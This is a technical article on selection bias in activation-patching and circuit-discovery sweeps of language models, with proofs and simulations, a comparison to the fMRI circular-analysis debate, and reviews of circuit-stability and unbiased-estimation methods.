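An interval for a paired advantage is only reliable if the researcher chose the site before looking at the prompts. In a sweep, researchers usually score every site on one set of prompts and report the highest score, with an interval calculated as if that site had been the only candidate. Asiaee warns that such intervals are too optimistic. The reported score is also too high on average, even when each site's score is unbiased. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

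### A short proof

Let $\theta_j$ be the true mean effect of patching site $j$ and $X_j$ the mean that the researcher measures on a sample of prompts. The measured mean differs from the true one by an error that averages zero over repeated samples:

$$X_j = \theta_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad E[\varepsilon_j] = 0$$

In any sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of any particular site, so $\max_k X_k \ge X_j$. Averaging both sides over repeated samples gives

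$$E\left[\max_k X_k\right] \ge E[X_j] = \theta_j$$

This is true of every site, including the one with the largest true effect. Therefore

$$E\left[\max_k X_k\right] \ge \max_k \theta_k$$

The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal, independent or equally large. The two sides are equal only if a site with the largest true effect ranks first in every sample. Otherwise, a site sometimes ranks first partly because the sampled prompts happened to inflate its measured effect, and new prompts may not do the same.

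### Choosing the wrong site and overstating the right one

A sweep can pick the wrong site, and it can misestimate the effect of the site it picks. If $J$ is the site with the highest score, $X_J$, and $\theta_k$ is the true effect of site $k$, then the chosen site's true effect is $\max_k \theta_k - \theta_J$ below that of the best site, and its score overstates its true effect by $X_J - \theta_J$.

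Suppose a researcher compares two layers and picks the one with the higher measured recovery. The true recoveries are 0.45 and 0.40, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.057, with independent errors. The researcher picks the weaker layer 27% of the time. On average, the chosen layer's measured recovery is 0.463 and its true recovery is 0.437, so the measurement overstates the layer's effect by 0.026. That average true recovery is also 0.013 lower than if the researcher always picked the better layer.

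A researcher can choose the wrong site or overestimate the winner's score, and either error can occur without the other. When all sites are equally good, no choice is wrong, but the winner's score is still too high. Picking the weaker of two nearly equal layers loses little recovery, but the mistake matters if the claim is about where the model does something.

### 32 equally good layers

Suppose a model has 32 layers, and patching any one of them gives a true mean recovery of 0.30. A researcher tests each layer on 50 prompts, and recovery has a standard deviation of 0.40 across prompts. The standard error of each layer's mean is then 0.40 / √50 ≈ 0.057.

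The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer's measured recovery therefore averages 0.30 + 2.07 × 0.057, or about 0.42, which is 0.12 above its true value. The plot of the sweep would show a peak even though the true curve is flat.

An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 0.11, to each side of the measured value. The average overstatement is larger than that, so the winning layer's interval typically lies entirely above the true value. Any single layer has a 2.5% chance of scoring so high that its interval lies above the true value, so the chance that this happens to none of the 32 layers is $0.975^{32}$, or 44%. In the other 56% of sweeps, the winner's interval misses the true value, practically always because it is too high.

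The best site's score overstates its effect more when the test has few problems and each is scored yes/no. If patching any one of 32 layers repaired half of all problems, the best layer in a test on 30 problems would repair nearly 70% of them on average.

### What makes the bias larger or smaller

The table changes one feature of the example at a time. All sites have the same true effect except in the last row, and their errors are independent except in the row on correlation.

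| Sweep | Average overstatement | 95% intervals that miss the truth |
|---|---|---|
| One layer chosen in advance, 50 prompts | 0 | 5% |
| 32 layers, 50 prompts | 0.12 | 56% |
| 144 heads, 50 prompts | 0.15 | 97% |
| 1,056 heads and MLP blocks, 50 prompts | 0.18 | over 99.9% |
| 32 layers, 200 prompts | 0.06 | 56% |
| 32 layers, 50 prompts, errors correlated at 0.7 | 0.06 | 17% |
| 32 layers, 50 prompts, one better than the rest by 0.40 | almost 0 | 5% |

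The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidate sites. Going from 32 candidates to 1,056, a 33-fold increase, multiplies it by only about 1.6. The increase harms the interval's reliability much more, because the interval is already narrower than the overstatement at 32 candidates.

Using more prompts shrinks the bias in proportion to the standard error, so quadrupling the prompts halves it. With the 1,000 prompts that Meng and colleagues used for causal tracing, the overstatement in the 32-layer example would be below 0.03. But the best layer's confidence interval shrinks at the same rate, so when the layers are equally good it still misses the true value 56% of the time, though by a smaller amount.

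**Correlated scores** reduce the bias. A sample with many easy prompts raises the scores of all layers, but only the part of the error that differs between layers affects which one scores highest. If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation $r$, the overstatement is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-r}$, which is 0.55 for a correlation of 0.7. Neighbouring layers often have especially similar scores. If the 32 layers formed eight groups of four with identical scores, the sweep would in effect compare eight candidates, and the overstatement would be 0.08.

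The bias nearly disappears when one site is clearly the best, because that site would win on almost any sample. In the example, a lead of 0.10 over the other 31 layers still leaves an overstatement of about 0.09, while a lead of 0.20 reduces it to 0.02. The overstatement depends on the lead, not the size of the effect. If all 32 layers had a true recovery of 0.90, the winner's score would be just as inflated as it is at 0.30.

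When some sites have noisier scores than others, the highest score is more likely to come from a noisy site. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.20 for half of the layers and 0.60 for the other half. The highest score would almost always come from the noisier half, and the average overstatement would rise from 0.12 to 0.15.

### The same error in brain imaging

Neuroscientists argued about this problem in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to blood flow in tens of thousands of small cubes of the brain, called voxels. The analysis is circular if researchers use the same data to find voxels that respond to a task and to report how strongly those voxels respond.

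Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They didn't conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may often be small or affect only a side result.

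One of their demonstrations shows that splitting the data doesn't help if the selection comes first. People in a scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant, depending on the task. The researchers used all the data to select voxels that distinguished any two conditions. They then divided the data, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier seemed to identify both the type of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when random numbers replaced the brain data. When the researchers selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the task but stayed above chance, at about 75%, for the type of object.

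A more heated dispute followed *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009). Vul and colleagues had noticed studies reporting correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality, although the measures seemed too unreliable to allow correlations much above 0.74. They asked how the correlations in 55 articles had been calculated and received replies for 53. In 28 of the articles, the researchers had selected voxels because they correlated with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

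To show how this works, Vul and colleagues compared ten days of temperature readings from an Alaskan island with the prices of 3,315 securities on the New York Stock Exchange. They kept only the securities whose correlation with the temperature passed a high threshold, and the average correlation among those was −0.87. This correlation is no use for predicting prices, because some of the 3,315 securities were bound to match the temperature by chance.

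#### What the critics disputed

The published replies disagreed about how much the inflation mattered, but none defended the inflated correlations as accurate. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, argued that searching the whole brain, with a proper correction for the number of tests, is a valid way to find regions with a real correlation. They estimated the average bias in the survey's correlations at about 0.12, which they called modest. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations”*, considered the criticism overstated and its main points already familiar. Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition”*, likewise described the problem as a type of selection bias that is neither new nor unique to fMRI.

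The defence of whole-brain searches is sound, but it concerns only whether an effect exists, not how large it is. Lindquist and Gelman, in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, point out that correcting for many tests doesn't remove the overstatement of effect size. The same is true of patching. In the 32-layer example, a corrected interval would be wide enough to contain the true value at least 95% of the time, but its centre would still be 0.12 too high on average.

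Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, accepted that the correlations were inflated but blamed small samples and strict thresholds. If a study measures 20 people in ten brain regions fixed in advance, and the true correlation in each region is 0.4, only observed correlations of at least 0.6 pass the corrected threshold, and these average 0.69. Reporting only the significant regions therefore inflates the correlations even though no one searched for the best voxels. A researcher who fixes ten heads in advance and then describes only those that "worked" makes the same mistake.

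In their *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations”* (2009), Vul and colleagues agreed that small samples make the inflation worse. They rejected the figure of 0.12 because the bias depends on each study's sample size, threshold, number of voxels, noise and true effect. They knew of only one reanalysis with separate data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, reducing the share of variation explained from 66% to 31%. But one case isn't enough to tell what is typical.

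Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and three other participants in the debate later wrote *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* together. They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, but not on whether papers should ever print them. Nichols, one of the five, added that the bias shrinks to zero as the true effect grows. That is right when researchers select everything above a threshold, because a strong effect passes on any sample, but it doesn't carry over to picking the single best site, where a strong effect can have many equally strong rivals. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) still included circular analysis ten years after the dispute.

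Language model researchers can deal with this problem more easily than neuroscientists can, because patching another 500 prompts costs far less than scanning more people. They can choose the site using one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.

### Why subtracting a control doesn't remove the bias

Comparing a site with a control on the same prompts cancels the differences between easy and hard prompts, but it doesn't remove the selection bias. Subtracting the same control score from all 32 layers leaves their order unchanged, so the same layer still ranks first, and its advantage over the control is overstated by as much as its recovery was.

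Take 50 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.40, and let the recoveries of all 32 layers and the control have correlation 0.7 with one another across prompts. The layers are equally effective, and the control was fixed in advance:

| Best of 32 layers | Recovery | Paired advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| Half-width of the 95% interval | 0.111 | 0.086 |
| Intervals that miss the truth | 17% | 26% |

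Pairing narrows the interval without moving its centre, so the interval misses the truth more often.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed the same effect by simulating a noisy brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, with a strict correction for the number of tests, and then tested the difference between A and B in those voxels. The true difference between A and B was zero, but the measured difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations. The selection had favoured voxels where noise raised the signal in A, and subtracting B couldn't remove that noise.

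#### The control needs the same search

Suppose a clean donor and a random donor both have a true recovery of 0.30 at each of 32 layers, with independent measurement errors. A researcher picks the layer where the clean donor's measured recovery is highest, then patches in the random donor at that same layer. The clean donor's measured recovery there averages 0.42 and the random donor's averages 0.30, so the clean donor seems better by 0.12. If the researcher also searches for the random donor's best layer, both averages are 0.42 and the false advantage disappears.

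Vul and colleagues describe a study of jealousy that has this flaw. It reported that activity in one brain region, the insula, had a correlation of 0.88 with self-rated jealousy in men and −0.03 in women. In another region, the correlations were 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had chosen the insula location for its high correlation in men, and the other location for its high correlation in women. Each comparison was between a correlation found by searching in one sex and an unsearched correlation in the other, so random data could have produced the same apparent difference between the sexes.

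Both searches also need the same number of candidates. If all components are equally effective and their errors are independent, then with 50 prompts the best of 1,056 beats the best of ten random ones by about 0.10 on average. This false advantage grows to 0.18 if the comparison is with the average of the ten.

Searching equally over both sets of scores cancels the bias exactly only when the two sets have a similar pattern. Suppose the clean donor has a true recovery of 0.80 at one layer and far less elsewhere, while the random donor has a true recovery of 0.30 at every layer. The clean donor's best score is barely overstated, but the random donor's best score averages 0.42, so the measured advantage is about 0.38 instead of 0.50. Understating the site's advantage is usually a safer mistake than reporting one that doesn't exist.

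### Picking the best site for each prompt

Some researchers choose the best site separately for every prompt and then average the recoveries at those sites. This makes the bias far worse, because each choice depends on a single recovery, with a standard deviation of 0.40, instead of a mean with a standard error of 0.057. For 32 equally effective layers with independent recoveries, the average of the highest recoveries is 2.07 × 0.40 = 0.83 above the mean recovery of any layer. With a correlation of 0.7 between layers, the average is still 0.45 too high.

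More prompts don't help at all. They only give a more precise average of the winning scores.

The average of the best recovery on each prompt measures how much of the behaviour a researcher could restore by picking the best layer separately for each prompt. It doesn't describe any one site. Clipping recoveries at 1 hides the problem, because implausible values above 1 are reduced to 1 and the average then looks excellent.

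### Searching for the effect of a cited authority

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports a search whose result disappeared in follow-up tests. The researchers gave DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer. For example, without the sentence, the model correctly linked Pope Urban II's words about Jerusalem to pilgrimage, but it switched to trade routes when the sentence said the professor favoured that answer.

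They wanted to find where in the model the professor's supposed opinion changes the answer. They patched activations from the run without the professor into the run with the professor, and measured how much of the original margin between the right answer and the suggested one returned. They clipped this recovery to the range from 0 to 1. The result of each test was the mean recovery on questions where the model had switched its answer, minus the mean on control questions where it had kept the right answer. A positive difference would suggest that the patch undoes the professor's influence specifically.

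| Test | What it examines | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Matched controls | Switched questions against similar controls | not positive |
| Answer position | Whether the position of the suggested answer explains the effect | not positive |
| Post-reasoning | The same comparison after the model's written reasoning | not positive |
| Cross-fit layers | Candidate layers chosen on other questions | not positive |
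| Scan | Every combination of layer and token position | positive |
| Selected sites | The sites picked by the scan, patched together | negative |
| Held-out test | Sites chosen on some switched questions and tested on others | negative |

The scan compared 144 sites, covering six layers and the last 24 token positions of the input, on 33 switched questions and 33 controls. With a standard deviation of 0.40 in each group, the standard error of the contrast at one site would be about 0.10. If no site had any specific effect, the best of the 144 would still show a contrast of about 0.26 with independent errors, or 0.14 with errors correlated at 0.7. These figures are illustrative, but they show that we should expect a positive result from the scan even without a specific effect at any site.

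The cross-fit test only partly protected against selection bias. Li and colleagues chose the candidate layers using other questions, but still picked the best layer and position separately for each question. They did this for both switched and control questions, so the resulting inflation should partly cancel when the two groups are compared.

Of the seven tests, the held-out test is the most informative about whether the scan's result generalises, because it measures the effect on switched questions that weren't used to choose the sites. The test is imperfect because one control question appears in more than one round, but its negative contrast does not support the scan's peak. If the paper had reported only the scan, readers would have seen a heat map with a promising site and no sign that it failed on other questions.

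The negative contrasts, however, are weak evidence in the other direction. The denominator of the recovery is the gap between the original margin and the margin with the professor, and Li and colleagues warn that this gap varies between questions and can change sign. Suppose a patch moves the margin by 1 logit on every question. If the professor had lowered the margin by 8 logits on a switched question and by 1 on a control, the recoveries are 0.125 and 1. The contrast is strongly negative, although the patch moved both margins by the same amount.

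Clipping distorts the contrast further, because it hides any differences between questions above full recovery. The score also measures only the next token's logits, so the model might have written the same answer even when recovery was high. For these reasons, Li and colleagues don't conclude that the professor's influence is weaker or absent at the sites they tested. The influence may be spread over many sites, or their methods may be unable to isolate it.

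## How often the same site wins on new prompts

A sweep can pick the wrong site as well as overstate its effect. A layer number has no standard error in the usual sense, so researchers measure how uncertain the choice is by repeating the search and counting how often the chosen site changes.

### Repeating the whole search

The bootstrap, which gives an interval for a site's advantage, also works for the choice of site:

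1. Draw as many prompts as in the original sample, with replacement.
2. Rerun the whole search on them, including any step that used the prompts, such as making a shortlist.
3. Record the site or set of sites that wins.
4. Repeat this at least 100 times.

A site's selection frequency is the share of reruns in which it wins. Suppose in 100 reruns, layer 13 wins 6 times, layer 14 wins 38, layer 15 wins 41 and layer 16 wins 15. The evidence for layer 15 over layer 14 is weak, but every winner is in layers 13 to 16, so that range would describe the result better than a single layer.

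Rerunning a sweep takes almost no extra compute. A site's recovery on one prompt doesn't depend on the other prompts, so the researcher can save all the recoveries once and average the relevant ones for each sample of prompts. ACDC has to run again from the start for each sample, because each deletion depends on the earlier ones.

If the search returns a set of sites, researchers compare two reruns by their Jaccard overlap, the number of shared items divided by the number of different items in the two sets together:

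$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two sets of five heads that share four have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. The usual summary is the mean overlap across all pairs of reruns. When each rerun picks a single site, each pair scores 1 or 0, so the mean is the share of pairs that agree, which is 0.33 in the layer example.

A single differing edge lowers the overlap more when the circuits are small. If two circuits have seven edges each and differ in one, their overlap is 0.75. With 100 edges each, it is 0.98.

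High overlap also doesn't show that a set is specific to the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, searched for circuits on 1,000 single examples of each of six tasks, in five models. For each task, they kept the heads and MLP blocks that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. This common set typically made up 88.6% of an example's circuit. But the sets for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with about 0.05 for random sets of the same size. Removing another task's set lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. A site may win on every sample because the model needs it for almost any task. At the level of single neurons, the common set made up only 3.9% of an example's circuit, but removing it hurt its own task much more than others.

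### Two biases of the bootstrap

A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and leaves out others, so on average it contains only about 63% of the original prompts. Its scores have error from both the original sampling and the resampling. As estimates of the true effects, averages over a bootstrap sample of 100 prompts are therefore about as noisy as averages over 50 new prompts.

Bootstrap resampling can make a circuit look less stable than it is. Suppose a search keeps every edge whose measured effect is more than two standard errors from zero. An edge with no true effect passes in 4.6% of fresh samples but in 15.7% of bootstrap samples. The bootstrap reruns therefore contain more edges with no true effect, and many of these differ from one rerun to the next, which lowers the Jaccard overlap.

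The bootstrap can also make a single winner look too stable, because every rerun resamples the same prompts that made the site win. If two sites are equally good, the original winner has a 50% chance of winning on fresh prompts, but on average it wins 75% of the bootstrap reruns. Generating new prompts avoids both problems and is often easy for tasks built from templates.

### How much circuits change between samples

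Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this instability in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B's instruction-tuned version. Their three tasks were the Mary and John task, continuing a range of years, and subject–verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb).

In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often close to half its mean on the Mary and John task and the year task. When the effects were estimated from gradients with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

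If the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts is half the mean effect, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, or 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. Two edges whose true effects differ by 5% can therefore easily swap places in a ranking of thousands of edges.

Méloux and colleagues then searched for circuits with EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input. They ran the search on 100 bootstrap samples, and also on new datasets and paraphrased prompts. These are the mean Jaccard overlaps:

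| Task and model | Bootstrap | New dataset | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Mary and John, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Mary and John, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Range of years, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Range of years, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
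| Verb agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Mean | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

GPT-2 small's perfect score on verb agreement comes from a circuit with a single edge. Without that score, the bootstrap mean would be 0.50.

New datasets gave more stable circuits than resampling the old one, which is odd because fresh samples of the same size should vary at least as much. For Llama on the Mary and John task, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap test, but on only 15% with new datasets. The two errors in a bootstrap sample may explain part of this gap, but resampling alone is unlikely to cause so large a difference, so the datasets probably differed in other ways too.

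A circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of prompts has not captured the behaviour, so its low overlap is weak evidence about circuits that have. Circuits that match the model more often are better evidence, and they also changed considerably. GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task had 11% disagreement and an overlap of 0.67, and the two Llama models on the year task had 21% disagreement and overlaps of 0.42 and 0.33.

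The search settings also affected which circuit was found. Méloux and colleagues compared seven versions of the search for Llama Instruct on the year task. Six gave circuits with errors of 19% or 20%, but one of these circuits had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. As with repeated ACDC runs, different sets of edges can apparently perform equally well.

Varying several settings at once in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits for the year task. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit and 94 in at least 30% of them. The most frequent edge, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 91.5%. The paper lists four edges that appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, but elsewhere gives the number as seven. An unstable circuit can therefore contain a small set of stable edges, which selection frequencies reveal but a mean overlap would not.

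Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. In their bootstrap tests, only the one-edge circuit meets this threshold. If a search returns a single site, the same site would have to win about 89% of the time to meet it. A fixed threshold is hard to apply to small circuits because, as in the seven-edge example, two circuits that differ in only one edge would fail it.

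### Noise in the search or differences in the model

Méloux and colleagues mostly measure how much circuits change. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) separate three kinds of variation and give a different explanation for each.

**Resampling variance** is the change in a circuit when the researcher draws new prompts from the same distribution. Wu and colleagues attribute part of it to how EAP-IG calculates scores. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, even if the activation changes most where the gradient is small. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies each step's change by that step's gradient and adds the results.

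In one example, an activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, and the gradient at those steps is 1, 0 and 1, so the true effect is 2/3. CEAP gives this value, but EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11. Both methods correctly give 1 for a second activation, so EAP-IG ranks the weaker activation first.

Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP orders effects correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. A transformer is more complicated, so they also tested the method in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models on the same three tasks. They drew four samples of 1,000 distinct prompts each from about 10,000 and searched each template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. They did not consistently reproduce the model's behaviour better, so the gain is mainly in stability.

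**Rephrasing variance** remains even with a better search, because the model itself seems to process different templates differently. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 individual prompts. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them.

A circuit found on one prompt can reverse the model's preference on another. One prompt began "The senators like to watch television shows and", and a second began "The teachers the parent". Their circuits had an overlap of 0.126. On the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one, and the prompt's own circuit gave it 0.07 more. The first prompt's circuit gave the wrong form 0.22 more. The second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt, giving the right form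 a lead of 0.26, compared with 0.35 in the full model.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because there is no limit to the number of templates, but this goes further than their evidence. An unlimited number of templates could still share a small number of circuits, and their verb templates formed only two clear groups. Their warning about untested templates is still sound. They also found that models trained to have mostly zero weights don't use one circuit for all templates.

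**Sample-wise variance** is the variation in how well one circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on different prompts. Wu and colleagues call it largely benign. Their score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so, like recovery, it is unreliable when the full model's effect is close to zero. On one prompt, a 31-edge circuit scored 0.267 away from the ideal value, while a larger circuit scored about 80 away. The worst scores usually came from prompts on which the full model's effect was tiny, and the error before division tended to be small on those prompts. Division by a tiny effect explains the extreme scores, but a circuit that favours the wrong verb is still a real failure.

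Méloux and colleagues found a circuit overlap of about 0.80 after paraphrasing, while Wu and colleagues found almost none between some templates. Both results could hold, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets. If each dataset contains a similar mix of templates, the averages can agree even when individual templates use different circuits. Méloux and colleagues also didn't paraphrase the verb task, where Wu and colleagues found the sharpest split. They recommend reporting stability, which is useful, but a low value could mean either that the search needs more prompts or that the prompts need separate searches.

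### Two groups of prompts behind one average

Suppose half of the prompts use template A and half use template B, and three sites have these recoveries:

| Site | Template A | Template B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| R | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If P and Q are the only candidates, the winner of each bootstrap rerun depends on which template happens to appear more often. Each site wins about half the time, however many prompts the researcher uses. If R is also a candidate, it wins almost every rerun on a large dataset, although it isn't the best site for any prompt. The researcher couldn't tell from R's stable average or its selection frequency of nearly 100% that there are two groups. Changing the mix to 70% template A would raise P's average to 0.56 and make P the winner.

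Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, created such a mixture on purpose. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they searched for circuits for addition, for remembering which object is in which box, and for an equal mix of the two. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model:

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
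|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mix | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit's edges show that it combines two mechanisms: 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A high score doesn't show this, because the mixed circuit does well on both tasks.

The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that variant and 0.27 when the question asked for the eighth object. In the task of continuing a repeated sequence, however,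 circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs.

Prompts in the Mary and John task also fall into groups. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits for single prompts and found that in GPT-2 small the circuits cluster by the order of the names. "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" lead to different circuits even when John is the giver in both. In Pythia-160M, smaller differences in wording matter more. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, describes a learned feature that seemed important for the task as a whole but was active in only one of the two name orders.

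The post's remedy is to report the variance between prompts next to the mean. In the example above, the standard deviation of recovery is 0.40 for P and 0 for R. A high variance can have other causes, so researchers should also report results for each known template separately.

If the groups are unknown, researchers can try to find them from the data. Rai and colleagues calculated attribution scores for every edge on every prompt, grouped prompts with similar scores and searched each group separately. This grouping separated different tasks completely. In four of the seven pairs of variants whose circuits transferred in neither direction, it produced a clear division, with different circuits covering different variants. Random grouping produced some division in only two of the seven. Outside these seven pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

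The number of groups also depends on the method. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) grouped arithmetic problems by the similarity of their circuits and found about five groups with a threshold of 0.6 but only one with 0.4. Trying many ways to divide the prompts and reporting the clearest also introduces selection bias.

### A guarantee against small changes to the dataset

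Repeated searches estimate how stable a result is, whereas Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Certified Circuits* that some decisions about a circuit cannot change when a researcher adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ prompts.

Anani and colleagues run an existing search 1,000 times, each time on a random subset of the dataset made by deleting each prompt with probability $p$. Their method includes an edge if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs and excludes it if it is absent from more than a share $\tau$. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the edge out of the final circuit. They use a statistical test to allow for sampling error.

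The proof relies on the deletions. If two datasets differ in $r$ prompts, all the differing prompts disappear from a run with probability $p^r$, and the search then sees the same data in both cases. Changing $r$ prompts can therefore change an edge's selection frequency by at most $1 - p^r$. An edge that starts above $\tau$ stays above one half if

$$r \le \frac{\ln(1.5 - \tau)}{\ln p}$$

With $p$ = 0.6 and $\tau$ = 0.95, one changed prompt can lower the frequency by at most 0.40, from 0.95 to 0.55. Two could lower it to 0.31, so the guarantee covers only one.

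Anani and colleagues state that the certified decision stays the same, but they prove only that most runs still agree with it. A frequency of 0.55 is a majority but is below the threshold of 0.95, so the method could abstain if rerun on the changed dataset.

Deleting more prompts lets the guarantee cover more changes but leaves less data for each run. In GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts per task, the reported guarantees cover 8 to 59 changes. The larger ones use $p$ = 0.99, which leaves one prompt per run on average and none at all in 37% of runs. An edge could appear in 90% of those runs only if the search returned edges even without data, so these guarantees depend on how the software handles an empty dataset. The guarantee of nine changes for the Mary and John task uses $p$ = 0.95 and is less affected because fewer than 1% of its runs are empty.

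On the Mary and John task, the certified circuit needed 12.9% of the model's edges to reach full accuracy, compared with 30% for ordinary EAP-IG. On the year task, it needed 1%, compared with 4%. Some of this difference may come from selection, because Anani and colleagues tried nine combinations of $p$ and $\tau$ for each task and reported the best.

The extra compute depends on the search. In an image network, 1,000 complete runs took about 1,007 seconds, compared with one second for a single run. Saving each image's scores and just re-averaging them cut this to 2.4 seconds, but that shortcut isn't available for searches like ACDC. Small datasets are also a problem. With 50 images, the method abstained on 50% to 75% of components when the guarantee covered many changes.

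The guarantee also doesn't cover an entirely new set of prompts, because that would change every item in the dataset. It doesn't solve the problem of mixed groups either. If P and Q were the only candidates in the earlier example, each would win about half of the runs, and the method would abstain on both, even though each is the best site for half of the prompts.

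## Estimating the chosen site's effect without selection bias

On average, the highest score in a sweep overestimates the effect at the winning site, so a researcher needs another way to estimate it. Several methods are available, but they estimate different quantities.

### What the estimate should describe

Let $\theta_j$ be the true paired advantage of site $j$ over its control, and let $J$ be the site that wins the sweep. The researcher may want any of these estimands:

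- **The effect at the named site**, $\theta_J$. If layer 15 won, this is the true advantage of layer 15.
- **The average effect of the selection procedure**, $E[\theta_J]$. This is the average true advantage of the winners if the researcher repeated the whole search many times on fresh prompts. Different layers may win different searches.
- **The effect of the truly best site**, $\max_k \theta_k$, whichever site that is.

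In the earlier example, two layers have true recoveries of 0.45 and 0.40. The effect at the named site is 0.45 if the procedure selected the stronger layer and 0.40 if it selected the weaker one. This effect averages 0.437 over repeated runs of the procedure, while the effect at the truly best site is 0.45.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study the same problem in business experiments, where a company tests several treatments and adopts the one with the best result. They call the true loss from adopting the wrong treatment regret, and link it to the two ways of measuring the overstatement:

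$$\underbrace{X_J - \theta_J}_{\text{against the chosen site}} = \underbrace{X_J - \max_k\theta_k}_{\text{against the best site}} + \underbrace{\max_k\theta_k - \theta_J}_{\text{regret}}$$

Here $X_J$ is the chosen site's measured score. In the two-layer example, the averages are 0.026 = 0.013 + 0.013. An estimate that is right on average for the chosen site is therefore too low on average for the best site, unless the search always finds the best site.

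| Method | What it estimates or covers |
|---|---|
| Frozen site, measured on separate prompts | The named site |
| Conditional interval | The named site |
| Cross-fitting or nested cross-validation | The average of the selection procedure |
| Bonferroni or largest-deviation interval | The winner of each sweep, in at least 95% of sweeps |
| The same intervals, if all sites have equal half-widths | Also the truly best site |

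### Splitting the prompts

The simplest method uses separate prompts for choosing the site and for measuring its effect:

1. **Divide the prompts by template.** All prompts from one template go into the same set, either the selection prompts or the reporting prompts.
2. **Sweep the selection prompts.** The researcher can search freely here, comparing layers, corruptions and scores as often as they like.
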